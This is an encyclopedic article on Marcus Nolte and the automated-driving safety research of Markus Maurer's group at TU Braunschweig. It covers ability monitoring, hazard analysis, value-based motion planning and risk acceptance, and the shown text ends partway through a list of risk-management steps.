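# Marcus Nolte and automated-driving safety research at TU Braunschweig

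## Studies, research projects and positions

Marcus Nolte is a German electrical engineer who works on the safety of automated road vehicles. He studied at TU Braunschweig, became a research associate at its Institute of Control Engineering in May 2014, and wrote his doctoral thesis there in the group of Markus Maurer, a professor of automotive electronics. He worked on his projects in teams, and most of his publications have several authors.

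In an ordinary car, a person brakes or steers when the electronics fail or something unusual happens in traffic. An automated vehicle does all the driving itself for at least part of a journey. At Level 4 of the six-level scale from the engineering association SAE, it needs no human fallback within its intended conditions. Its maker therefore has to show before release that the vehicle is safe enough. Test drives alone cannot show this, because there are more possible situations in open traffic than anyone can test.

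*Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2014*, the yearbook of Maurer's group (Maurer, Matthaei and Reschka, 2014), contains ten forecasts by Maurer. He wrote that engineers knew of no method for proving, at an affordable cost, that automated vehicles stay below the residual failure rate society decides to allow. He also expected accidents, some fatal, however good the technology became. In December 2023 Maurer took several rides through San Francisco in Waymo's driverless cars, which strengthened his belief in this means of transport. But he added in the preface to *Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2023* (Maurer and Loba, 2023) that single rides cannot show whether the cars are as safe as society demands.

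### Basic terms

Engineers define risk as the severity of a possible harm combined with its probability, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A vehicle that is safe in this sense still carries some risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, and a risk acceptance criterion is the rule people use to judge whether it is tolerable.

When a car drifts out of its lane, the drifting is a hazard, a potential source of harm in how the vehicle behaves. Engineers derive a safety goal from the hazard. This is a top-level requirement that prevents the hazard or limits its effect, for example that the car must not leave its lane unintentionally. Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, they also assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest), which sets how rigorously they must meet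 the goal. The car may also drift when no component has failed, for instance because low sun hides the lane markings from its camera. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

A skill is an activity the vehicle must carry out to drive, such as detecting lane markings. An ability is a skill together with how well the vehicle can currently perform it, so a car in low sun still has the skill of detecting lane markings but less of the ability. Self-perception is the vehicle's continuous estimate of its own condition and abilities. Motion planning computes the path and speed for the next few seconds. A behaviour specification defines, in prose or a formal language, how the vehicle should act in given traffic situations.

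### Studies and Stadtpilot

Nolte wrote in a short self-portrait for the 2014 yearbook that he chose Braunschweig because of its success in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 US contest for driverless cars in mock city traffic. In the second semester of his bachelor's degree, he took a job as a student assistant maintaining the institute's web pages and, by his own account, never really left the institute. According to TU Braunschweig, he received his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 2011 and his master's in the same subject in 2014.

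Maurer has held the Braunschweig chair since 2007 and runs the group for electronic vehicle systems. He finished a doctorate on automated driving in 2000 under Ernst Dickmanns at the Bundeswehr university in Munich, and worked from 1999 to 2007 at Audi, where he headed the development of driver assistance systems. In 2013/14 the group had twelve research associates, including Nolte. Around the time Nolte arrived, the group set up a regular workshop in which each doctoral student had two hours to present unfinished work and its problems to Maurer and the other doctoral students.

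Nolte wrote both of his student theses in the Stadtpilot ("city pilot") project, which the university launched in the summer of 2008 as the successor to its Urban Challenge entry and funded itself. The project aimed to drive autonomously on Braunschweig's ring road, in regular public traffic and under the normal traffic rules. The first such drives took place in 2010 with a safety driver on board, and the group presented them to the press that October. Stadtpilot left open how such a car could be released for use without a person supervising it.

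By 2014 the test car, Leonie, had a laser scanner at each corner, two more at the front and rear, and a rotating one on the roof that measured about 130,000 points per turn, ten times a second. Maurer and colleagues describe an ongoing rebuild of the software. The group wanted Leonie to rely less on precise maps and satellite positioning, which are not always available in the narrow, tree-covered streets along the western part of the ring. The new system design also separated self-perception, which Nolte later worked on, from perception of the surroundings.

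Nolte's master's thesis was about estimating a car's pitch angle from camera images. This angle changes when the car brakes or accelerates and its body tips forward or back. Software that infers distances from where objects touch the road in the image will get those distances wrong if it doesn't account for the change.

Nolte gained his first practical experience of image processing in the Carolo-Cup, a yearly contest at TU Braunschweig in which student teams build 1:10 scale model cars that must park, follow a course and avoid obstacles on their own. He was a member of the Braunschweig team, CDLC, and then learned more about image processing during a six-month internship at Bosch in Hildesheim. On 24 October 2014 he received the Erwin Marx prize from the foundation of the VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, as the best electrical engineering graduate of the academic year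 2013/14.

### Controlling Concurrent Change and MOBILE

By the time of the prize, Nolte had been on the institute's staff for five months. His first project there was Controlling Concurrent Change, an interdisciplinary research group funded by the German Research Foundation. Nolte began his report on the project in the 2014 yearbook by criticizing how manufacturers updated vehicle software. They did so almost only to fix errors. They very rarely added functions to cars already on the road, because each addition required extensive new testing, and they left safety-critical areas such as vehicle dynamics control untouched.

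The project aimed to develop mechanisms and infrastructure software for adding or rearranging functions in a system while it was running. Formal checks were to replace some laboratory testing and cover both safety and security. Maurer's institute supplied applications for the other teams to test their results on: an extensible system for controlling vehicle dynamics, a modular speed control and a parking system. By the time of the report, the speed control existed as software, and the team was integrating it into a test vehicle called MOBILE.

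The institute built MOBILE, a fully electric car, with the university's Institute for Engineering Design and with advice from Chris Gerdes's laboratory at Stanford. Each of its four wheels has its own drive motor, steering and electromechanical brake. The car therefore has twelve actuators for the three motions possible on a flat road, which are moving forwards, moving sideways and turning. Engineers call such a vehicle over-actuated. It can produce the same motion in many ways, so the remaining wheels may be able to compensate for a fault in one of them. The team had already begun to study what happens when a brake locks. It also built its own control units and therefore knew all the software running in the car, which a research group cannot expect with a converted production model.

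In 2014 Nolte still expected to concentrate on image-processing algorithms within this project. The university's later profile lists his main interest as systems and safety engineering, applied to motion planning for vehicles that take account of their own condition and of risk. No published account explains the change, but the project is a plausible reason, because a car whose software changes on the road and whose actuators can stand in for one another has to keep track of what it can still do. Two of Nolte's colleagues, Andreas Reschka and Richard Matthaei, were already discussing the question when he arrived, and gave a seminar talk in the summer of 2014 on Controlling Concurrent Change as a challenge for functional safety and perception.

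The whole group was moving in the same direction. Maurer wrote in the 2014 yearbook that research on automated driving would be less and less visible as new functions, because researchers had already built prototypes of many of them, and that the field would need new measures of system performance. He also acknowledged the limits of a university. While planning aFAS, a project on a driverless protection vehicle for motorway roadworks, the group had learned that it lacked the processes to program control units to ASIL D, so it decided to contribute concepts instead.

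Nolte continued to do practical work with vehicles. In September 2022, Agapius Bou Ghosn, a doctoral student at Mines Paris, came to Braunschweig for three months. He wanted to train neural networks to estimate a car's speed and sideways slip using only its standard sensors, and to match the readings of a high-precision instrument as closely as possible. Nolte helped to collect the driving data and develop the solution. The work led to a paper at the 2023 Intelligent Vehicles Symposium.

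### VVMethoden, ATLAS-L4 and the cooperation with Volkswagen

The cost of testing, which had held back software changes in Controlling Concurrent Change, was an even bigger problem for whole automated vehicles. Part of the group's work on this problem came through Volkswagen, for which it was a subcontractor from 2012 in UR:BAN, a publicly funded project on driver assistance in cities. In that project, Fabian Schuldt looked for a way to run fewer tests, many of them in simulation, without reducing coverage. He first applied his method to an assistant that helps drivers through narrow passages such as roadworks. The method is Schuldt's, but the cooperation with Volkswagen was part of the setting in which Nolte worked.

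Records show that Nolte himself worked on two later projects. One of them, VVMethoden ("verification and validation methods"), started in July 2019 with 22 partners and 26.7 million euros from the German economics ministry, and was due to end in December 2023. It followed PEGASUS, which had worked out how to test Level 3 functions, those that still need a human ready to take over, on motorways. VVMethoden covered Levels 4 and 5 in cities and put more weight on the safety argument, the structured case linking the claim that a system is safe enough to the evidence for it. The Braunschweig institute described the system under development, derived a safety concept and a functional architecture with other partners, and recorded traffic data in the city.

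ATLAS-L4 dealt with automated trucks that drive on the motorway between logistics centres at Level 4. Its twelve partners began work in January 2022 and had funding until the end of 2024. The institute analysed standards from several bodies to work out what a safety argument for such a truck should contain. It also worked on self-monitoring and on a test plan for the whole vehicle. Staff converted the institute's existing models of operating environments and desired behaviour from VVMethoden into SysML, a modelling language for systems engineering, so that the truck project could use them.

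For 2022/23, Maurer and Loba name Nolte as one of five authors of the report on each project. The reports do not divide the work by person, so his own share is hard to isolate. *Risk Management Core*, a 2023 paper from VVMethoden, has Nayel Fabian Salem as lead author and Nolte as one of six co-authors. It proposes a process for bringing the estimated risks of an automated driving system step by step into line with the risks people accept. In the same year, Nolte headed a working group on value-based development at the federal transport ministry's round table on autonomous driving, and reported on a related project for the Daimler and Benz Foundation.

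### The workshop series

The clearest evidence of Nolte's work as an organiser is the workshop series "Ensuring and Validating Safety for Automated Vehicles". The group started it out of dissatisfaction. Nolte wrote in the 2023 yearbook that safety was gaining attention at the main conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport systems, but that there were still too few papers on it and the people working on it could have been in closer contact. The workshops were meant to bring them together and give them an expert audience for their results.

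After the pandemic, the series resumed in Aachen at the 2022 Intelligent Vehicles Symposium. The sixth workshop followed in Anchorage, Alaska, on 4 June 2023, with about 50 people on site and online. Nolte opened it, chaired the panel discussion and gave a talk on the German round table. His fifteen co-organisers included Maurer, Gerdes, Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford, Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, Martin Törngren of KTH in Stockholm, Hong Wang of Tsinghua University and two researchers from Intel. Only one of the six talks, on quantifying SOTIF validation, had gone through the regular paper review. The other five were guest contributions, including one by Gerdes on turning the legal duties of human drivers into engineering requirements.

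### Doctorate and last documented post

The university's page about the workshop still describes Nolte as a doctoral student, but later papers cite his finished dissertation, whose German title translates as "Value- and ability-based motion planning for autonomous road vehicles: a systemic approach". *Automated vehicles* (2026) dates the thesis to 2024, while *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) dates it to 2025. German candidates usually defend a thesis first and publish it later, which could explain both dates, but the exact date of the doctorate is still unclear.

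His last documented post is research associate at the Institute of Control Engineering in the academic year 2022/23, when the staff list still gave his title as M.Sc. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites a two-part article from 2025 on the safety and risks of autonomous road vehicles, which Nolte published as first author in NZV, a German journal of traffic law. At least three of his co-authors on the article, Niklas Braun, Torsten Fleischer and Viktoriya Kolarova, had worked with him at the ministry's round table.

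## From hazard analysis to a vehicle that monitors its abilities

Nolte's dissertation bases motion planning partly on a vehicle's abilities, so the vehicle needs a way to measure them. At Level 4, it cannot rely on a driver to notice that spray hides the road or that the brakes feel soft. In *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017), Nolte, Bagschik and colleagues showed how engineers can derive this monitoring from the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 already requires.

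The underlying idea is older, as Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) recount in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*. In 2000 Maurer wrote that an automated vehicle needs a model of itself to react responsibly, and other researchers at the Bundeswehr university in Munich then used networks of abilities to choose driving behaviour. Andreas Reschka developed these into skill and ability graphs, first in a 2015 paper co-authored with Nolte and others, and then in a dissertation. As lead author of a 2017 paper, Nolte tied the graphs to the safety process of ISO 26262. The paper combined Nolte's project, Controlling Concurrent Change, with an example colleagues had worked out in aFAS.

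### The roadworks vehicle and its safety goals

When road workers move slowly along the hard shoulder of a German motorway, a protective vehicle drives behind them. Trucks that crash into this vehicle are a major cause of death among the workers, so the aFAS consortium, led by the truck maker MAN, set out to make the vehicle driverless.

The vehicle has four operating modes. In Manual Mode, a person drives it to the site. Safe Halt stops it and keeps it stationary, and the operator has to pass through this mode to start automated driving. In Follow Mode, the main one, the vehicle follows the left-hand marking of the hard shoulder at no more than 10 km/h, about 80 to 100 metres behind the leading vehicle. On slip roads, which are harder for its sensors, it switches to Coupled Mode, in which it copies the leading vehicle's path over a radio link and ignores the markings.

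The hazard analysis produced 59 hazardous scenarios and 17 safety goals, but the team had to drop one function before it could finish. Graubohm and Maurer (2024), in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* ("Special demands of automated driving on design"), report that the vehicle was originally supposed to pass obstacles on the hard shoulder by moving into the right-hand lane. The team could not make this safe within the project, and keeping the function would also have ruled out a general ban on crossing the marking between the shoulder and the lane.

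Entering moving traffic was one of the most obvious hazards. A hazard's ASIL depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the driving situation occurs and how well people can still control the event. Since the protective vehicle has no driver, the last factor refers to other road users. If the vehicle swerved out with its wheels turned fully left, it could cause a fatal crash involving several cars. This could happen during most of its working time, and other drivers would have little chance to react. The team therefore assigned the highest level, ASIL D, and set the safety goal of limiting left steering lock to 3 degrees. Motorway bends are wide enough for the vehicle to follow within this limit.

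A vehicle steering 3 degrees to the left can still leave the hard shoulder, but it does so slowly enough for others to respond. The team rated this remaining hazard ASIL B and added the goal of always keeping a safe distance from the left marking.

The two goals need different technical solutions. Engineers can build the steering limit into one small part of the system, where it holds regardless of what the cameras detect. Nolte and colleagues considered this feasible to ASIL D with manageable effort. Keeping a distance depends on every component from the camera to the steering, as well as on the light and the condition of the paint at that moment. Tests before release cannot show that the vehicle will always be able to keep its distance, so it has to keep checking as it drives.

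### From a skill graph to an ability graph

To find out what the vehicle should check, engineers draw a graph of the skills it needs for a manoeuvre. Each skill is a node with arrows to the skills it depends on, and the arrows never form a loop. For the protective vehicle, Follow Mode is at the top, with visible behaviour such as following the hard shoulder directly below. Skills of perception, planning and action come next, and the sensors and actuators are at the bottom. The engineers draw this graph while they are still describing the vehicle, before they choose hardware or software, so they can use it in the hazard analysis.

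They attach the safety goals to the vehicle's visible behaviour, because this is what can directly endanger other people, and then derive requirements for the underlying skills. In the paper's example, the vehicle must stay at least 0.28 metres from the left marking. For the skill of controlling sideways motion, this becomes a requirement that the controller overshoot by no more than 0.28 metres. The numbers are best read as an illustration. An overshoot of 0.28 metres preserves the required distance only if the vehicle aims to stay at least 0.56 metres from the marking, and at 0.56 metres there is no margin for errors in locating the marking. The paper does not give the distance the vehicle aims for.

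On the road, the skill graph becomes an ability graph. Software compares measured values with the requirements and gives each node a performance level. If dirt makes the lane marking hard to detect, the estimates of the vehicle's distance and angle to the marking become less certain, so the perception ability drops. Because the controller uses these estimates, the ability to control sideways motion drops too, even though the steering works properly. This weakens the ability to follow the hard shoulder, and therefore Follow Mode as a whole. The vehicle can then change to Safe Halt.

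Stopping is a safe response in every situation the protective vehicle is meant for, because the vehicle is slow and stays in a limited area. Nolte and colleagues acknowledged that a safe state is much harder to define for vehicles with a wider range of functions. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot simply stop.

They also did not settle how to calculate the performance levels. Passing low-level values up the graph unchanged adds little, so they proposed combining and weighting them, and recording the origin of each combined value so that the software does not merge measurements that depend on one another. The monitor can also be wrong, because perception software may report too small an uncertainty or miss a marking. They therefore called for plausibility checks and for knowing whether the uncertainty estimate is optimistic. The paper does not report an experiment with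 such a monitor.

The team injected faults to test the protective vehicle's safety mechanisms and drove it on a closed track, then on a newly built motorway that was not yet open, and finally in traffic. At the public demonstration in 2018, nobody was inside it, but a person in the leading vehicle could stop it by radio. These trials support the safety concept more than the idea of ability monitoring. Graubohm and Maurer thank Reschka, Gerrit Bagschik, Torben Stolte and Markus Steimle for developing the vehicle at the institute, and do not mention Nolte.

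### Looking for what the graph leaves out

Experts draw the skill graph, and if they forget a skill, or a circumstance that weakens one, the vehicle will not monitor it. A more systematic search can reduce this risk. Graubohm, Loba, Nolte and a colleague (2023) tested such a search for SOTIF in a project with Volkswagen, described in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*. They looked for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour although no component has failed.

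Graubohm and colleagues used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Analysts start from a known hazard, in this case that the vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian. They model the vehicle as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, and look for unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because it is missing or wrong, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. For each unsafe command, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how it could come about and cause harm. Graubohm and colleagues added a final step, naming the triggering conditions behind the scenarios.

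In one scenario, the vehicle reacts too late to a person in its path because its perception system has supplied wrong information. A low sun is a possible triggering condition. The analysts connect the two by recording the weakness that makes the scenario possible, which is that the sun can dazzle the sensors and the perception system may not be robust enough against this.

They derived twelve unsafe commands and 103 loss scenarios from this single hazard. They set aside 48 of the scenarios, mostly failures of control units or communication networks, which ISO 26262 already covers. They linked the other 55 to 18 triggering conditions, some of which applied to more than 40 scenarios.

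Other researchers had criticised STPA for offering so little guidance that it ends in random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues agreed that the guidance was thin, but found STPA more targeted than brainstorming and less dependent on individual experience. STPA doesn't identify the hazards themselves, though, and if the analysts overlook a kind of dangerous behaviour at the start, they will also miss everything that follows from it. The paper leaves open how to check that an analysis was thorough enough and whether the method would scale to a complete vehicle.

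Engineers who know that low sun matters still need to choose what the vehicle should measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, which Nolte did not co-write, discusses this choice for a vehicle approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. The vehicle cannot directly measure how likely its software is to miss the pedestrian, but it can use substitutes, such as the perception model's estimate of its own uncertainty, the time of day, the weather or the vehicle's speed. The paper describes a process in which safety engineers work down from the safety requirements while the specialists for each function work up from the faults they know. It also mentions similar monitoring at the robotaxi companies Zoox and Waymo, but reports finding no public account of how either company chooses its indicators.

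### A vehicle's model of itself

Monitoring is only useful if its results reach the part of the system that decides how to drive. Nolte co-wrote several papers on system architecture that address this connection. One from 2017, led by Simon Ulbrich, places self-perception alongside perception of the surroundings. Another from 2018, led by Bagschik, describes the vehicle in separate views of its skills, functions, software and hardware, and links them so that engineers can trace a behavioural requirement to a component.

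In 2020 Nolte and colleagues brought the terms together in a taxonomy. They defined self-representation as the set of explicit internal models from which a system can infer its own state and assess its possible actions. Self-perception is the process that supplies knowledge about this state, using both internal sensors and sensors that observe the surroundings. The models cover the vehicle's shape, dynamics, abilities and architecture, and requirements such as controller timing. Reschka had earlier defined self-representation only as a picture of the system's performance in the current situation, which Nolte and colleagues considered too narrow.

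In the taxonomy, the self-representation excludes the vehicle's mission. Whether an ability is sufficient depends on the manoeuvre, so the vehicle judges this when it assesses its situation. Nolte and colleagues expressed the result as a set of admissible actions, A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int. An admissible action must be acceptable given the surroundings (A_env) and within the vehicle's current abilities (A_int).

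They illustrated this with two automated vehicles that both intend to drive straight across an intersection. The first has no sensor coverage to the rear. It can still cross, but it should not brake hard because another vehicle may be close behind. The second cannot detect anything to its left, so it has to stop.

Nolte and colleagues thought vehicles were unlikely to have a backup for everything, because of the cost and the physical limits of sensors. Even a fully redundant vehicle, which could go on driving as before when a backup took over, would have to check whether it was still within the conditions it was designed for. They did not reject backups, though, because decisions about manoeuvres can take seconds and a critical fault may need a much faster response.

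### UNICARagil and the overall performance value

The group put these ideas into software in UNICARagil. The German research ministry funded the project with about 26 million euros from February 2018. Eight universities, led by RWTH Aachen, worked with industrial partners on four automated prototypes that shared a modular platform: a taxi, a shuttle, a delivery vehicle and autoELF, a family vehicle for people who cannot drive alone, such as children. Maurer and Loba (2022) report in *Elektronische Fahrzeugsysteme 2022* that the Braunschweig institute developed autoELF and worked on safety and self-perception. The monitoring was meant to produce a single performance value for the whole system, and the institute built a display for it in autoELF.

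*A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems* (Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) explains how the monitor arrives at such values. (The group's later papers use "capability" for both skills and abilities.) Every node in the graph can be good, probably good, probably bad or bad. At the bottom of the graph, the software reads error flags and measurements, such as the voltage at the motors' power electronics or the uncertainty of the vehicle's estimated position. Experts write the rules that set the values of the nodes above. Under one rule, control of the vehicle's forward motion is bad if motion estimation is good and deceleration is probably good but acceleration is bad.

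The software turns these rules into a Bayesian network, which calculates how strongly to believe in each of the four states of a node, given the nodes it depends on. It then condenses the four beliefs into one number:

b = 0.5 + (B₁ + wB₂ − wB₃ − B₄) / 2

B₁ to B₄ are the beliefs in the four states, from good to bad. The parameter w, which the team set to 0.33, determines how much the two "probably" states count. The result is 1 if the node is certainly good and 0 if it is certainly bad. It measures belief in good quality, not the probability of an accident.

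The team tested the monitor in a simulation that combined data recorded in a UNICARagil vehicle with inserted faults. The vehicle was driving at 50 km/h and could either keep its speed or stop. When one of its four motors failed, the value for acceleration fell from 90 to about 63 percent, and with two failures to 37 percent. Under the monitor's rules, the weakest ability determined the value for keeping speed. This value was about 54 percent after one motor failure and dropped to 34 percent when the position estimate also became unreliable, as can happen when buildings block satellite signals. Schubert and colleagues suggested excluding manoeuvres below 50 percent, which in that last case would leave only stopping.

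Stopping scored much higher because it depends mainly on the brakes. But the team had assumed that the hydraulic brakes and all control units were working perfectly, and that the vehicle detected motor failures immediately. The monitor also took the position uncertainty from the same filter that estimates the position. If that filter understates the uncertainty, so does the monitor, which is the problem the 2017 paper had pointed out for lane markings.

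The expert rules are a further limit. A node with three inputs already has 64 combinations of states for experts to assess. The 2022 yearbook described the expert-based method as a universal concept, but according to the 2024 paper, its rules are valid only for the one scenario, and extending them to many would be impractical. Schubert and colleagues thought it would be problematic to release a vehicle whose supervision relied on expert intuition, and wanted to replace the rules with measured relationships.

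Nolte is the third of four authors of the 2024 paper. Like the 2017 paper, it derives what to monitor from requirements on the vehicle's behaviour. UNICARagil also helped to fund the 2020 taxonomy, which Nolte led. Four other people wrote the yearbook's chapter on the project. These publications suggest that Nolte played a leading part in developing the concepts and contributed to the paper on the monitor, but they do not show who wrote the software.

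### Predicting control performance from simulations

In May 2026 the group published a way to replace expert rules for one ability, following a planned path. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) cites Nolte's 2017 and 2020 papers and the dissertation, but Nolte is not an author. The researchers simulated the test vehicle MOBILE on 222 road segments from Braunschweig's ring road, with 15 manoeuvre variants per segment and ten conditions of the steering and drive, from intact to severely impaired. In each of the 33,300 runs they recorded how far the vehicle strayed sideways from its path.

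They trained a neural network on these data to predict a lower and an upper bound for the deviation. They then adjusted the bounds using 4,000 runs kept out of training, so that the true deviation would lie between them in at least 90 percent of cases. This technique, called conformal prediction, works whatever the quality of the network, but a poor network produces wide, less useful intervals.

Intervals that contain the true value 90 percent of the time on average can do so less often under some conditions. With the ordinary method, the intervals contained the true value in 94.3 percent of the test runs on straighter roads but only 84.8 percent on curvier ones. When the team adjusted the bounds separately for each group of roads, the figures were 90.5 and 90.8 percent.

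In one example, a parked vehicle blocks the lane and MOBILE has to change lanes at 50 km/h or stop. It has about 0.75 metres of room on each side. With severely impaired steering, the vehicle was predicted to stray by at most 0.45 metres during a gentle lane change, and it strayed by 0.26 metres in simulation. For the sharpest lane change, the predicted maximum was 0.87 metres, so the system would reject it. If the system had to reject every variant of the lane change, the vehicle would stop in its lane.

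For this one ability, the method largely replaces expert rules with simulation data, and its output is in metres, which people can check against lane width. People still choose how to describe the manoeuvres and how much deviation to allow. Choosing the allowed deviation is fairly easy next to a parked vehicle but much harder if a pedestrian might step out from behind it. The prediction also does not address skills missing from the graph, since it does not cover perception, motion planning or the behaviour of others.

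The monitor's intervals show how uncertain a prediction is, but up to one case in ten may still fall outside them, and that limit is guaranteed only for conditions like those in the data. Reuter and colleagues acknowledge that simulation alone cannot establish how reliable the predictor is on real roads. The predictor also needs data on how much steering and drive each wheel has left, so an undetected fault would make the prediction too optimistic.

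## How values and risk enter driving decisions

Ability monitoring can determine how well a vehicle can currently brake or steer, but not how slowly it should pass a parked van. That depends on how much delay is worth accepting to protect someone who may be standing behind the van. Human drivers make this trade-off all the time, mostly without thinking about it, whereas engineers make it in advance for a whole fleet of automated vehicles.

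### The project on value-based decisions

In 2016 the Daimler and Benz Foundation began funding a project by Maurer's group on such trade-offs. It dealt with everyday traffic, whereas public debate had centred on dilemmas in which someone is bound to get hurt, according to the foundation's 2020 account of the work, *Value-based decision-making*. The project's researchers, including Nolte and Susanne Ernst, identified four values that matter for driving: safety, mobility, comfort and compliance with traffic law.

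The group developed the wider idea of value-based design with Chris Gerdes at Stanford, as Maurer wrote in Maurer and Loba's yearbook for 2021/22. Jason Millar and colleagues at the University of Ottawa contributed the ethical perspective.

Many motion planners compare possible paths with a cost function, which adds up penalties for such things as delay, harsh braking and closeness to obstacles. The planner selects the path with the lowest total, so the penalties determine how much of one value the vehicle gives up for another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car can drive past 100 metres of parked cars at 50 or 30 km/h. Driving at 30 km/h takes 4.8 seconds longer. If engineers set the penalties so that the car slows down only when this lowers the risk of a collision by more than one in a million, they have treated one collision as equal to 4.8 million seconds of delay, or about 56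 days. They may never have written this figure down. The link to cost functions is an inference from how such planners usually work, but it fits the group's later findings.

Salem, Nolte and Maurer reported in the same yearbook that they had started with algorithms that could weigh values during the drive, then noticed how heavily the engineers who design these algorithms influence which values count and by how much. They concluded that the public should take part in discussing the values if people are to accept the result.

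Nolte took the idea to the transport ministry's round table. There, the working group he led wrote a provisional definition of value-based development, which he reported in Maurer and Loba's next yearbook. Under this definition, developers take ethical values and trade-offs into account systematically and traceably, from the first design to the vehicle's behaviour on the road and over the product's whole life. They also discuss these values and trade-offs as openly as possible, inside the company and in public.

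### From a value to a limit on the planner

Nolte's thesis combines values and abilities in one approach to motion planning. The published accounts of the project show how a value could influence the planner, but they do not describe the thesis's argument or experiments.

The Foundation's example is a ball that rolls into the road from behind parked cars while another vehicle is approaching. A human driver slows down because a child may run after the ball. An automated vehicle needs either a fixed rule for balls or a way to draw the same conclusion, and developers cannot write a rule for everything that may happen on a road.

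A master's thesis from the cooperation with Ottawa explored the second option. The software connects the ball with a child, the child with a possible accident, and the accident with a breach of the value "safety". It uses the requirements linked to this value to derive limits for the current situation, such as a lower maximum speed or a minimum distance from the hidden area. The motion planner, which the project had built in 2019, must then find a path within these limits. The planner itself needs no concept of safety, and people can trace each limit back to the value behind it.

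The car's current abilities also restrict the planner, as in Nolte's 2020 taxonomy. For example, a car with weak brakes has to drive more slowly to offer the same protection.

There is little evidence that this works in a real vehicle. The pandemic delayed a demonstration in the group's test car, and the researchers planned to combine the software modules and test them in 2021. In the 2022/23 yearbook, Nolte was still planning a demonstration for the following year, in a real car that responds to simulated traffic. By then, he and his colleagues had modelled the parked-car case in SysML. With these models, developers could trace a value from the people who hold it, through the design trade-offs, to the vehicle's software interfaces.

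### Passing parked cars

A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. A car that reacts after a time t and then brakes with deceleration a needs the following distance to stop from speed v:

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 8.5 metres from 30 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 8.5 metres ahead, the car can just stop from 30 km/h, but at 50 km/h it has barely begun to brake when it hits the pedestrian at about 47 km/h. If a fault or a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car can be travelling at no more than about 23 km/h to stop within 8.5 metres.

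But the pedestrian may also step out closer to the car. To be certain of standing still by the time the pedestrian reaches its path, the car must react and brake in the time the pedestrian needs to get there:

v ≤ a·(s/u − t)

In this formula, s is the distance from the hidden position to the car's path and u is the pedestrian's speed. If someone is 2 metres from the path and walks at 1.6 m/s, the car may drive at about 22 km/h. If they run at 10 km/h, which even young children can do, the limit drops to about 6 km/h. The right speed therefore depends on an assumption about a hidden pedestrian, even though there usually isn't one.

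Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), with Nolte as third of four authors, studied a speed limit of this kind in simulation in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*. They assumed that someone, possibly a child, was about to step out of every hidden area large enough to conceal a person. Their limit depends on the vehicle's braking and reaction time, how well it detects hidden areas, and the assumed speed and size of the pedestrian. The limit is meant to prevent the front of the vehicle from hitting someone, but it does not cover a person who runs into the vehicle's side.

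Nolte summarised the results in the 2022/23 yearbook. The simulated road was about 140 metres long, with three hidden areas and a speed limit of 30 km/h. The first row shows the baseline, in which the vehicle ignores the hidden areas. The times in seconds and the average speeds are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Assumption | Increase in travel time | Travel time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
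| Nobody steps out | none | 17 s | 30 km/h |
| Good weather, pedestrians at up to 1.6 m/s | about 72% | 29 s | 17 km/h |
| Black ice, pedestrians at up to 11 m/s | about 350% | 76 s | 7 km/h |

The last case is extreme, since 11 m/s is a top sprinter's speed and nobody reaches it on ice. The middle case is more informative because it assumes only an ordinary walking speed of 1.6 m/s, yet it still adds almost three quarters to the travel time. Nolte expected that if every automated vehicle drove like this, traffic would soon exceed road capacity and block the roads.

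Existing rules give developers little guidance. In Germany, drivers may generally trust adults, but not children, to obey traffic law. Yet even careful drivers do not crawl past every parked car that might hide a child. Standard tests of emergency braking include a child stepping out from behind a vehicle, but the child moves at only 5 km/h, and the tests check how the car reacts rather than whether it slowed down beforehand. An EU regulation from 2022 requires automated vehicles to lose at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden area. Graubohm and colleagues considered this physically impossible in some cases because the pedestrian may appear too close to the car.

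They also found a tension in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. In its documentation, assuming that someone may emerge from any hidden area is described as too defensive. But the rules clear a vehicle of responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges this way only if the vehicle's average speed between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision was lower than the pedestrian's. To meet this condition, the vehicle might have to pass parked cars at less than 10 km/h.

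Graubohm and colleagues concluded that individual developers are not competent to choose these assumptions, which should rest on a broad public consensus. Their formula shows how much travel time each assumption adds. People need to know this before they can agree on an assumption, though the formula cannot produce that agreement itself.

### Comparing estimated and accepted risk

Any speed above a crawl leaves some risk, and the manufacturer has to show that it is acceptable. The same EU regulation requires manufacturers to define the acceptance criteria themselves. ISO 26262 helps only partly, because an ASIL determines which measures engineers must take but not how much risk those measures remove. This was good enough for driver assistance, where a human could override the system. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024; preprint 2023) proposed a process in which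 engineers state explicitly how much risk the measures remove.

The process needs knowledge of what causes accidents, a catalogue of traffic scenarios and at least one risk acceptance criterion. Engineers then go through three steps:

- **Risk analysis:** They look for scenarios in which a hazard can lead to harm, record them in a log, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
- **Risk evaluation:** They assign each risk to the criteria that apply to it, decide how different kinds of risk count against each other, and compare the result with the accepted level.
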